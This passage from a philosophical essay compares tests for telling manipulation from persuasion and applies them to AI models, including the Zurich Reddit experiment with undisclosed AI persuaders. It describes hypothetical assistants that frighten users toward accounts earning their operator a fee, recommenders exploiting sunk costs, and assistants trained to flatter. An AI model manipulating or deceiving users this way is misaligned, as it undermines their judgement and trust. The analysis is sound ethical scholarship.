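Gorin also has a more general argument. In many theories, a person's autonomy depends on whether her desires fit together, or whether she would accept how she came to have them. But a manipulator could shape those attitudes too, and his victim would then count as autonomous. This may only show that the theories are incomplete. The argument also fits slow, thorough manipulation better than the savings case. The fear answer did not change the woman's standards, so she could still disapprove of how it worked if someone explained it to her.

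Gorin still thinks manipulation is objectionable, because the manipulator deliberately influences people by a process that fails to track reasons. Sophie Gibert, whose 2023 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes, argues more radically that manipulation is never wrong in itself and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. This easily explains the dentist case, since patients have rights over their own bodies. On her view, the woman's complaint depends on what the operator owed her. She has a complaint if the operator promised impartial advice, because it broke that promise. If it promised nothing, she may have none, unless the fear answer infringed another right.

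### The objection from welfare

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives two objections to manipulation in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. Manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator rather than for themselves. He traces the second objection to a version of Mill's harm principle, that people know their own interests best and should be able to act on that knowledge without manipulation. From the standpoint of welfare alone, he regards the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and "genuinely interested in the welfare of the chooser".

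The variant resembles such an error in that the woman did not know her own interests best and the fear answer served them. But the operator meets only half of Sunstein's condition. It has all the figures, but it takes no interest in her welfare and would have given her the same answer if A had been worse. She gained because its fee happened to be attached to the better account. On a welfare-based view, one can therefore condemn the operator's general practice, which will cost other customers money, while finding no fault with her outcome.

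Now suppose a charity runs the assistant, earns no fee, and frightens users only when it has checked that A is better for them. If welfare is all that matters, the fear answer seems unobjectionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because most people think that manipulating someone for her own good can be wrong. A welfarist can still say that the charity should have shown the user the sum, because then she would know how to compare accounts next year. But this objection depends on a prediction about her future choices, and it would fail if she never opened another account.

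### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In a real case, people often object to several things at once. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned posts at random to three groups. In one, language models received only the post. In another, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post the system produced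 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content. None of the comments disclosed that an AI had written them.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, those based on the post alone 17 per cent, and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. The rate for human commenters was about 3 per cent. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half from the analysis because the posts were later deleted, which makes these figures less reliable. A delta also shows only that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view, which may not last.

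The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected to the profiling and to the characters the AI had played, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

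The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to the moderators, they also said the bot "did little harm". The university formally warned the lead researcher, but it described the risks as minimal and at first declined to oppose publication. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

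Critics disputed that the experiment was harmless. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who said the discussion among users showed that it had resulted in harm. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't.

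Loss of trust in a forum is a real harm, but it can't be the whole objection, because most of it came from users finding out about the experiment. If the experiment was wrong only because users were upset to learn of it, the researchers would have done better never to tell anyone, which seems backwards. The users were upset because they thought the researchers had already wronged them.

### Consent, deception and manipulation

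The researchers lacked consent from everyone they studied, including people who read a reply and ignored it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that participants must know a study's risks even if they are low. Users of r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments but had not agreed to take part in research or to have a model profile them. Personalised replies did barely better than replies based on the post alone, so the objection to profiling can't depend on how well it worked.

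Researchers can study live persuasion with participants' consent. All the participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which matched people with AI or human persuaders, gave informed consent. But the Zurich researchers argued that people may not behave normally when they know someone is observing them. That is a reason to want a field experiment, but it doesn't show that the people in it had no grounds for complaint.

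Every comment deceived readers by passing as human, and many also claimed an invented identity. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release and found that 43 per cent claimed some identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. Other comments made no such claim. One defended the seasoning of a supermarket's roast chicken and deceived readers only by hiding that an AI had written it.

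It is harder to tell whether the comments were manipulative. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 44 per cent contained cues for the availability heuristic, our tendency to judge by examples that come easily to mind. But people also use vivid examples in honest argument, and finding a cue doesn't show that it changed anybody's mind. Three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, which readers could at least try to check.

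The clearest candidates are comments that used the invented life as evidence. In one, the AI claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explain complex social issues better than most political analysts. A reader who gave weight to this testimony was relying on an experience that never happened, and had no way to examine it. The deception and the manipulation are hard to separate here, because the false story itself persuades the reader. They can be separated in the comment about the chicken, since a reader could weigh the case for the seasoning without caring who had made it.

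Gibert's view fits this experiment well, because people's rights to refuse to take part in research and not to be lied to explain most of the outrage. We hardly need to ask whether manipulation is wrong in itself. Gibert has fewer such rights to appeal to in the savings case. The woman knows that she is talking to an AI, has asked for its advice and is not an experimental subject, and the fear answer contains no invented parent. If she has a complaint beyond the undisclosed fee, it must be about how the answer influenced her, and to support it we need a test that can identify manipulation even where there is no lie or harm.

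## Which tests tell manipulation from persuasion without looking for harm?

If manipulation can be wrong without harming anyone, a test for it has to rely on something other than harm. Philosophers have based tests on what the person being influenced notices, how she decides, what state of mind she ends up in, and what the influencer cares about. They wrote most of these tests for human manipulators, who have intentions, but an AI assistant may not have any.

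### Influence the person does not notice

Susser and colleagues propose a hidden-influence test, which defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

Their reason is that people want their decisions to be their own. If you know that someone is trying to get you to do something, you can weigh that fact along with everything else. Even a person with a gun to her head understands what is happening and can explain afterwards why she obeyed. Someone under a hidden influence can't do this, because she never had the chance to consider one of the causes of her decision.

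*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example of manipulation without harm. You plan to spend the evening drinking martinis, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. By the hidden-influence test, they have manipulated you, even though your decision was better by your own standards. If they had instead openly tempted you with the finest martinis, you might have drunk them for bad reasons, but you would have known what your friends were doing and the decision would have been yours.

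The test has most trouble with manipulation that isn't hidden. In one of Gorin's examples, an employee tries to win a promotion by openly pushing his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. They say that if the rival can't resist, the employee has coerced him, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has acted on bad reasons. The claim about coercion is hard to accept, because a coerced person usually thinks clearly about a bad set of options, whereas the rival has a good option and a craving that stops him from taking it.

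Some philosophers require only that the manipulator hide his intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither what he is doing nor why.

Sunstein has a different objection, that it is unclear what an influencer would have to reveal. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking instead. The answer is sensible, but it widens the test. The bribe doesn't change how the pictures affect a smoker,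 only whether he is right about who is behind them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that conceals its fee may exert a hidden influence even if its advice is a plain list of figures.

### Influence that leaves too little room for reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein argues that an attempt to influence people is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate. This reason-engagement test doesn't require anything to be hidden, and Sunstein holds that manipulation comes in degrees. His reason for the test is that people who have been manipulated can justly complain that they had no fair chance to decide on their own. They often feel betrayed when they find out.

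The test can classify a guilt trip as manipulative even when its target recognizes it. In one of Sunstein's opening examples, a father in a remote town wants his grown-up child to visit, so he mentions the years he spent raising the child and wonders aloud how much longer he will live. His appeal can be manipulative if it keeps the child from thinking about whether to go. A sign warning drivers about deer is not manipulative. Many cases fall in between, because an influence can bypass deliberation entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, or only bias it a little.

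Susser and colleagues object to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's test. Sunstein thinks the police may be justified in manipulating a kidnapper. But if their trick is justified, Susser and colleagues argue, the police engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they ought to have, so by Sunstein's own test they didn't manipulate him. Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote, where he explains that "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. This removes the contradiction, but the test still gives us no way to decide how much reflection a choice calls for, though most of us would expect more for a mortgage than for a sandwich.

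A harder problem is that some choices don't call for reflection. People are often drawn to a food, or to each other, without thinking about it, and there is nothing wrong with that. Suppose a rival puts you off a man you like by repeatedly showing you the man's photograph next to pictures of rotting meat. The rival seems to have manipulated you, even though he hasn't deprived you of any reflection the choice called for. The philosopher Anne Barnhill raised such cases with Sunstein and discusses them in a published commentary on his paper (Barnhill 2016). Sunstein concedes that they suggest his definition doesn't cover all manipulation.

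In a later book chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect" its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition may cover the rival, who shows little respect for your ability to choose even if you weren't using it. But it makes the test harder to apply, because we have to know what respect requires.

### Influence that works through a mistake

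In a 1996 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle argues that manipulation resembles lying but isn't limited to false beliefs. On his faulty-state test, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and emotions ought to suit the situation. The entry's example is Iago, who plants false beliefs in Othello but also manipulates him through unwarranted suspicion and irrational emotion.

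An advantage of this test is that an influence can arouse emotion without counting as manipulation. A graphic film about texting while driving may frighten drivers without telling them anything new, but the danger is real and fear is a suitable response to it.

Susser and colleagues think Noggle's test gives the wrong answer about the friends who share articles on alcohol. The test implies that your friends didn't manipulate you, because the articles are true and relevant and your worry about your weight is your own, so nothing in your state of mind is faulty. People will probably disagree about this case. Anyone who thinks the friends were merely being tactful has a reason to prefer Noggle's test, but people who would feel like a puppet on finding out have a reason to prefer the hidden-influence test.

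Philosophers also disagree about whose standards decide that a state is faulty. In his early paper, Noggle uses the influencer's own standards, while others, such as Jason Hanna, use objective ones. Suppose a man believes that phone masts cause cancer, and he frightens his neighbour into moving house. Her fear is misplaced, but he thinks she ought to feel it. He seems mistaken rather than manipulative, which supports Noggle's choice.

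The hardest counterexamples to the test involve pressure. A mother whose teenager nags her for a phone may give in even though she correctly believes he doesn't need one and feels only reasonable irritation. It is hard to find a faulty belief or emotion in this case. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that she still makes a mistake, because she acts akratically, or against her own better judgement. His "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either in the person's state of mind or in the choice itself.

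The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says it remains to be seen whether philosophers will find this account of pressure convincing. The parent might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. She would then have made no mistake, so Noggle would apparently have to say that the teenager had not manipulated her.

### Influence without concern for reasons

Michael Klenk's 2022 account focuses on the influencer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Klenk thinks a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. This carelessness test could explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Iago and the teenager use very different methods, but neither cares whether his method shows the other person a good reason, as long as it works.

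The test suits systems that pick whatever gets results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender, a program that suggests what to watch next, trained to keep people watching. It might steer users into a long video series because people who have already spent hours on something are reluctant to stop. Its training need not favour suggestions that give people a good reason to watch.

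But the carelessness test can also classify an influence as manipulation when it seems entirely proper. Suppose a bank tries out 20 versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells the most accounts, which happens to be a clear table of rates and charges. Under the test, the bank manipulated its customers because it disregarded whether the page revealed reasons, even though the page contained the information they needed.

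A defender of the test could reply that the bank is manipulative and the customers were lucky, since next month's winning page might mislead them. This seems right about the bank but less convincing about a customer who read the table, compared the accounts and chose one. So the test may be better at judging those who try to influence people than at judging whether a particular person made up her own mind.

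Carelessness may be easier to overlook in an AI assistant than in a web page. Klenk (2025) argues that generative AI lets people experience technology as if it were human. We usually expect a human adviser to care whether his advice is sound, and users may expect the same of a system that developers trained only to please or to sell.

### When nobody intends the influence

If an assistant frightens a user because similar answers scored highly in training, it is unclear whether anyone intended to influence her that way. Carroll and colleagues wrote about such cases, in which a system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They identified incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ, but did not settle on one definition.

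A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find these incentives by drawing the training set-up as a diagram of causes and effects. A recommender has an incentive to alter your taste in news if the diagram has a path from its suggestions, through your taste, to its reward. But a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover the opportunity.

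Carroll and colleagues use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind. One definition they discuss, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly that a system intended an action if it took that action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because the model has no list of goals and expectations that researchers can read.

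Another approach they describe is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. In the savings case, researchers could move the operator's fee from account A to account B and let the assistant learn about the change. If it then began to frighten parents into opening B, that would be some evidence that it had been using fear to earn the fee. If it kept frightening them into opening A, it might just have picked up the habit from its training data.

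Covertness is the extent to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues note that even a system's designers may not understand its strategies, so users can hardly be expected to report them. They include harm because a main reason to study manipulation is to prevent harmful cases, but they acknowledge that some apparent manipulation is beneficial.

Later work has moved further from intention. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that tests based on trickery work well when a person uses AI as a tool, as in fraud, but badly when the system itself may be the manipulator. It warns that "emergent" manipulation, which nobody intends, may be a greater threat than deliberate misuse. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, takes the opposite approach to the related problem of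 deception, generalising concepts such as belief and intention so that they can apply to AI.

Some of the philosophers' tests are easier to adapt to an AI assistant than others. Sunstein's abstract applies the reason-engagement test to any "statement or action", so we could apply it to an assistant's answer without considering what produced the answer. The faulty-state test is harder to adapt because it refers to an attempt and, in Noggle's early version, to the influencer's own standards, which an assistant may not have. We would have to use objective standards instead, and look for mistakes the answer tends to cause rather than for an attempt to cause them. For the carelessness test, we could check whether anything in the assistant's training favoured answers that reveal reasons, and hold the developer responsible if nothing did.

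The hidden-influence test needs more revision. Susser and colleagues require that the manipulator intend the influence to be hidden, because people already expect natural and accidental causes to affect them without their knowledge. An assistant's habits are somewhere between accidental and intended, since somebody trained it and somebody may profit from what it learned. Susser and colleagues also suggest judging practices rather than single cases, by looking for concealment, targeting and the exploitation of weaknesses. We could look for most of these in an assistant, but to decide whether it was trying to conceal anything, we would still have to judge its intention.

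### What the person would accept on reflection

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes an informed-endorsement test that does not depend on intention. It is based on what a person would endorse for herself in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to her choice and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it tends to do the same to her beliefs.

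Tarsney has three reasons for defining manipulation this way. First, a system can mislead people without saying anything false, so a ban on falsehoods is too narrow. Second, it is controversial whether AI systems have mental states, and the definition shouldn't depend on the answer, because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous either way. Third, he wants to avoid paternalism. If manipulation meant leading people to act against their real interests, an assistant could exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get them off the sofa, and this wouldn't count as manipulation. Developers would then be deciding what is good for users, which Tarsney would rather leave to the users themselves.

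For the same reason, Tarsney's conditions are only semi-ideal. He doesn't assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions from what she sees. Researchers could therefore put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they choose, although he thinks doing this thoroughly for even one model would take thousands of hours.

The test works well for systems that people trust without checking. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so blindly that one could easily steer him past particular billboards or restaurants. If an app sent him on a slower route for this purpose, he would reject the route once he saw a map and the traffic reports. We can call this manipulation without knowing whether the app intended anything, even if he knew that it was choosing his route.

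Tarsney criticises Carroll and colleagues on both points. He thinks that asking whether a system acts "as if" it had an intention raises most of the same difficulties as attributing intentions to it, because a system's behaviour may affect people consistently without reflecting any coherent aim. He also thinks manipulation need not be covert, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are for.

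The savings case is the hardest one for Tarsney's test. He says a statement moves someone in the wrong direction if it tends to make her choose an option that she would, on informed reflection, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. Without the assistant's answer, the woman would have opened B. With full information she would see that A is exactly as good, so the test doesn't count an answer that leads her to A as manipulative, however the answer works. In the variant, A is better, so the answer moves her towards the choice she would endorse. The test doesn't use the word "harm", but it still compares results, so it tends to miss manipulation that leaves people no worse off by their own standards.

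Tarsney's definition of deception covers some cases that his definition of manipulation misses. Suppose the woman first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is the better account for her, and the assistant's answer raises this to 80 per cent. In the original case neither account is better, so the answer moves her further from what she would believe if fully informed, and it is deceptive. In the variant A is better, so the same change moves her closer to the truth. Tarsney could then object to the answer only if it misled her about something else, such as why A was better.

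We could repair the test by asking whether the woman would accept having been influenced in this way once she knew how the answer had worked on her. Tarsney avoids asking about the process because he thinks people can reach wise decisions by instinct or by unthinkingly following trustworthy advice, and he doesn't want to call this manipulation. But most people would presumably accept such influence if they knew how it worked, so the repaired test need not count it as manipulation.

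In both versions, somebody has to present the information and choose the order of the facts and the wording. If those choices steer people, we can't treat their verdict as entirely their own.

### Influence from someone who gains

The interested-adviser test, drawn from Mill's discussion of the pimp, is based on the idea that someone who gains from one particular choice can't be expected to advise impartially. It gives us good reason to be wary of a salesman on commission, even if we can't say what is wrong with his pitch.

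As a definition of manipulation, however, it includes some fair persuasion and misses some manipulation. A doctor who earns more from surgery may still explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives fairly. The friends who shared the articles about alcohol had nothing to gain, and neither would a charity that frightened people into saving more. It is best to treat a financial interest as a reason to look more closely at how someone is influencing us, and to use another test to decide whether he is manipulating us.

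The test is well suited to AI because we can find out who gets paid without knowing how a model works internally. But it can overlook incentives unrelated to fees. If developers train an assistant on users' approval, it has an incentive to flatter them whether or not anyone pays for its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues' idea of an incentive covers this case, but an incentive in training is not evidence that the system acted on it.

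### Speakers who only give reasons

T. M. Scanlon's "Millian Principle", from *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), is a limit on law rather than a test of manipulation. Under this principle, the state may not restrict speech because it gives people false beliefs, or because it leads them to do harm only by convincing them that the harmful act is worth doing. If a pamphlet persuades a reader that robbing banks is justified and he robs one, its author is not answerable, because the reader acted on his own judgement. It would be different if the pamphlet had given him the combination of the safe, which is a means of robbing the bank rather than a reason to rob it.

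Scanlon based the principle on the idea that autonomous people must regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. The principle therefore protects speakers only when their influence passes through the hearer's judgement, and we need something like the tests above to know when it does. An influence that bypasses the hearer's judgement loses only this protection, and the state would still need a positive reason to restrict it.

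In a second essay, *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), Scanlon stopped treating autonomy as a fixed limit on what the state may do, because he had come to think that the principle ruled out too much, including some reasonable restrictions on advertising. He proposed weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders instead. Audiences have an interest in good conditions for forming their beliefs and desires. This approach suits AI better than the original 1972 principle, which concerned acts by which someone intends to communicate. An assistant's answer may not be such an act, but the woman has the same interest in forming her beliefs under good conditions either way.

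Scanlon's original principle applies to speech addressed to one person as well as to the public. But we have less reason to be confident that a lone listener is using her own judgement. When a newspaper prints a misleading argument, its rivals can answer it and readers can hear both sides. Nobody else hears what an assistant tells one user, so nobody else can contradict it. The assistant can also choose the argument most likely to sway her.

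On the other hand, a user can question an AI, which she can't do with a newspaper. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues that users could ask a truthful AI whether an impartial auditor would find its last statement misleading. He thinks this is useful but not enough, because an unwary user may never ask, and a capable system might discourage the question by winning trust it doesn't deserve. So we have less reason to assume that open discussion will correct what someone hears in a private conversation, but privacy alone doesn't justify giving that conversation less protection.

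### What each test requires us to know

Some philosophers doubt that any single test can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen, who thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of a set of features it has, such as exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through, and that no one feature is necessary. Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition is possible, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for law. If they are right, a test can be useful despite counterexamples, and whether anyone could apply the test matters more. The table shows what we would have to know about an AI model and its user to do so.

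| Test | The model's aim | Its method | The user's awareness | The user's reflective view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-influence | Yes, unless we drop the requirement that the hiding be intended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reason-engagement | No | Yes, and how much reflection the choice calls for | No | No |
| Faulty-state | Yes in the 1996 version; no if we look only for mistakes it causes | Yes | No | Only for pressure, where we must know her better judgement |
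| Carelessness | Yes, or how training selected the method | Yes | No | No |
| Informed-endorsement | No | No, only its effect | No | Yes |
| Interested-adviser | No, only who gains | No | No | No |

Mill never stated a standard for identifying influence that overrides a person's own judgement against her will, but one can be reconstructed in the spirit of his work. Under this standard, an influence would be objectionable, whether or not it did any harm, if it failed to engage the person's judgement sufficiently and she would reject being influenced in that way once she understood how it worked. An adviser's financial interest would be a reason to examine the influence more closely, but not enough to condemn it.

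The first condition is Sunstein's reason-engagement test, and the second is the repaired version of Tarsney's. The second helps with the difficulty that the woman wants to open account A, because the way the assistant brought about her choice may be against her will even though the choice itself is not. It is debatable whether Mill meant this by using power over someone against their will, since he was thinking mainly of threats, punishment and social pressure.

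The hidden-influence test could provide evidence under the same standard, because people can't object to an influence they don't know about. The faulty-state test fits Mill less well. He wanted people to be free to make their own mistakes, and an authority that decided which emotions suit a situation could interfere with much ordinary persuasion. The carelessness test would be more useful for deciding whether to blame a developer than whether a user made up her own mind.

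## When does an emotional appeal by an AI damage autonomy?

Fear draws people's attention to a danger and gives it weight in their decisions, so an appeal to fear can help someone choose well if the danger is real and bears on the choice. A hiker who feels no fear on an icy ridge, for example, has failed to take in something about the ridge and is not thinking more clearly than his frightened companion. The objection to the fear answer therefore can't simply be that it appealed to the woman's feelings instead of her reason.

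*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophy paper about manipulating people for their own good, points out that that objection would condemn much of ordinary life. We appeal only to each other's feelings when we light candles for dinner with a partner or try to make a friend laugh. Horror filmmakers use every trick they know to frighten audiences, who don't object because they paid to be frightened.

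In *On Liberty*, Mill allows us to entreat people for their own good. This covers some appeals to feeling, because to entreat is to plead. Suppose a man has drunk four whiskies and his wife begs him not to drive home. He already knows the danger, but her plea reminds him how much she would suffer if he crashed. That is a good reason to take a taxi if he cares about her, but only because she really would suffer. Her plea works through his feelings and still leaves the decision to him.

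### The mob and the priests

Mill comes closer to drawing a line when he discusses a mob outside a corn-dealer's house. He thinks people should be free to publish the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who delivers it to the mob in a speech or on a placard. The opinion is the same, so the difference must lie in the circumstances. The mob is already angry, the corn-dealer is within reach, and nobody has time to answer the speaker, whereas someone who reads the opinion in a newspaper has time to change his mind before he acts.

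Mill describes the mob as "excited", and Tunick takes this to suggest that its members are less able to deliberate, so the speaker may be interfering with their autonomy. He adds that the interference would be worse if the speaker had worked them up himself. But Mill justifies punishing the speaker by the danger to the corn-dealer, and would presumably not punish him for exciting a crowd that endangered no one. The case suggests some conditions under which emotion overrides judgement, but it is weak evidence that Mill would restrict speech to protect the people who hear it.

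In an 1825 essay on Ireland, Mill considered emotional influence that threatens no third party. According to Tunick, critics had accused Catholic priests of extorting money for the "Catholic rent", a political fund, by refusing the sacraments to parishioners who didn't subscribe. Mill compared the priests with a Rev. Mr Wilson, who used the fear of God to get a guinea from a parishioner for the Bible Society. Neither used physical force, so if Wilson's influence was legitimate and the priests' was coercion, what made the difference? Mill asked in the essay how to define moral coercion and gave no answer, though he scoffed at the suggestion that a priest coerced people by writing in a black book the names of those who refused.

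We can answer part of his question by separating threats from warnings. A priest who refuses the sacraments imposes the penalty himself, so he is making a threat. A clergyman who says God will be displeased is warning of a danger he believes in and doesn't control. But we can't use this distinction to judge which warnings are acceptable. If Wilson had privately been an atheist, he would still have been giving a warning, and most of us would think much worse of him. The fear answer raises the same difficulty, since it warns the woman of a real danger that has nothing to do with which account she should open.

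Mill returned to religious fear in a later essay, *Utility of Religion*. Tunick reports that Mill seemed to doubt that the fear of hell was coercive, but worried that giving moral rules a supernatural origin protects them from discussion and criticism. A believer who thinks that doubt is itself a sin can't safely examine what he is afraid of. The woman's worry is much less confining, because she would risk nothing by asking the assistant whether B would protect her children equally well.

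### Four changes to the fear answer

In the original case, the woman's fear of illness is reasonable, but she is wrong to treat it as a reason to choose account A over B, because B would protect her children just as well. That mistake is enough to make the answer manipulative under the faulty-state test. The answer also does little to engage her judgement about the accounts, because she spends her time thinking about illness when the choice depends on interest and charges.

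Now suppose that account B locks her money away for the year, while A lets her withdraw it. If the assistant briefly mentions that she might fall ill and need the money, the worry this causes draws her attention to a real difference between the accounts. This doesn't seem to damage her autonomy. The carelessness test may still count against the answer, because an assistant that learned only to win customers for A would have mentioned illness whatever B's terms were. As with the bank that tried out 20 web pages, that is a fair criticism of the assistant's training but not of the woman's decision.

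The strength of the fear matters too. The assistant might write ten paragraphs about the hospital, the funeral and the children's foster home. All of these are possible but unlikely within a year, so her fear would be out of proportion to the danger. The fear might also leave her unable to think about anything else, including whether she wants the higher rate.

Strong fear is not always excessive, and the assistant may not have caused it. Suppose she tells the assistant that she received a serious diagnosis an hour ago. The assistant replies, correctly, that A would let her reach her money, and urges her to open it at once. Her terror suits her situation and bears on the choice, so the appeal passes the faulty-state test. But a decent doctor wouldn't press her to choose a treatment right after delivering the diagnosis. The assistant is taking advantage of a moment when she can't deliberate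 well, as the speaker does with a crowd that was angry before he arrived. The reason-engagement test accounts for this better. Who caused the fear affects how much we blame the assistant, but not how well she can deliberate.

The table compares these versions, assuming that the assistant's training rewarded it only for getting people to open A. It leaves out the hidden-influence test because its result depends on how much the woman notices. She will almost certainly notice the talk of her children, but she may not realise that nothing else in the answer favours A.

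| Version of the answer | Reason-engagement | Faulty-state | Carelessness | Informed-endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts are equally good, and the answer dwells on illness | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| B locks the money away, and the answer mentions illness briefly | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| B locks the money away, and the answer spends ten paragraphs on illness and death | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
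| B locks the money away, and the answer urges her to act an hour after a diagnosis | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |

The informed-endorsement test never counts against the answer, because A is at least as good as B in every version.

The last thing to vary is whether she can reconsider before she commits. One bank might put a button for opening the account directly below the frightening paragraph. Another might take a day to process her application and then send her a plain summary to confirm. With the second bank, her fear will have passed by the time she confirms, and she can decide calmly. This improves her position under the reason-engagement test but makes no difference under the informed-endorsement test, which already assumes that she has time to reflect. But the pause protects her only if she uses it, and many people would confirm without reading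 the summary, much as the woman in the original case never thinks about her choice again.

### Comfort

The fear answer pushes the woman towards a particular account, but people often try to change how someone feels without wanting them to do anything. Suppose a man tells an assistant that his dog died this morning. The assistant replies that the dog was lucky to have him, and he feels a little better. Few people would say that the assistant manipulated him.

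The tests work poorly in this case. The assistant knows nothing about how he treated the dog and would have said the same to anyone, so it looks careless about reasons. Grief is a fitting response to a death, so under a strict reading of the faulty-state test, even gentle soothing moves him away from the emotion he ought to have. The reason-engagement test is hard to apply because he has no decision to make.

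But comforting someone can be objectionable. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly tries to make other people happy. She convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. The paper argues that the people she manipulates would have a fair complaint if they found out, even though she means well and mostly makes them happier.

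The paper explains this with a "veto power view" of well-being. On this view, things like love, knowledge and pleasure are good for you only if you are willing to have them, and you may want them but be unwilling to get them in a particular way. A single man might want to fall in love but not want his friends to engineer it by seating him next to someone at dinner. If so, their matchmaking can't benefit him, and they can't excuse it by pointing to how happy he is.

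This view would give the woman in the variant a stronger complaint, since her extra $15 would not be a benefit if she was unwilling to gain it through fear. But it is hard to believe that the money would not benefit her, because it will buy the same groceries however she got it, and she could be glad of it while resenting the assistant's method. The widow's case supports the view better, because she might well prefer grief to happiness based on a lie.

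The paper's remarks about openness are more helpful. A person in distress is usually open to a friend's comfort, and the friend notices if this changes. The man with the dog was probably looking for sympathy. Someone who asks whether a lump in her neck needs a doctor wants an answer, and an assistant that only soothes her may remove a fear she needs. Amélie never gave the widow a chance to refuse. Comfort seems to damage autonomy when it replaces information the person wanted, or when she would reject it if she understood how it worked.

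If a friend comforts you all evening, part of the comfort is learning that somebody cares enough to stay. The same words from an AI assistant are much weaker evidence of this. A user who understands that may not mind, just as people don't mind crying over a novel. But a user who believes that an app misses him has a reason to keep it company, and a business that earns money from his attention could exploit this.

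### Saying goodbye to a companion app

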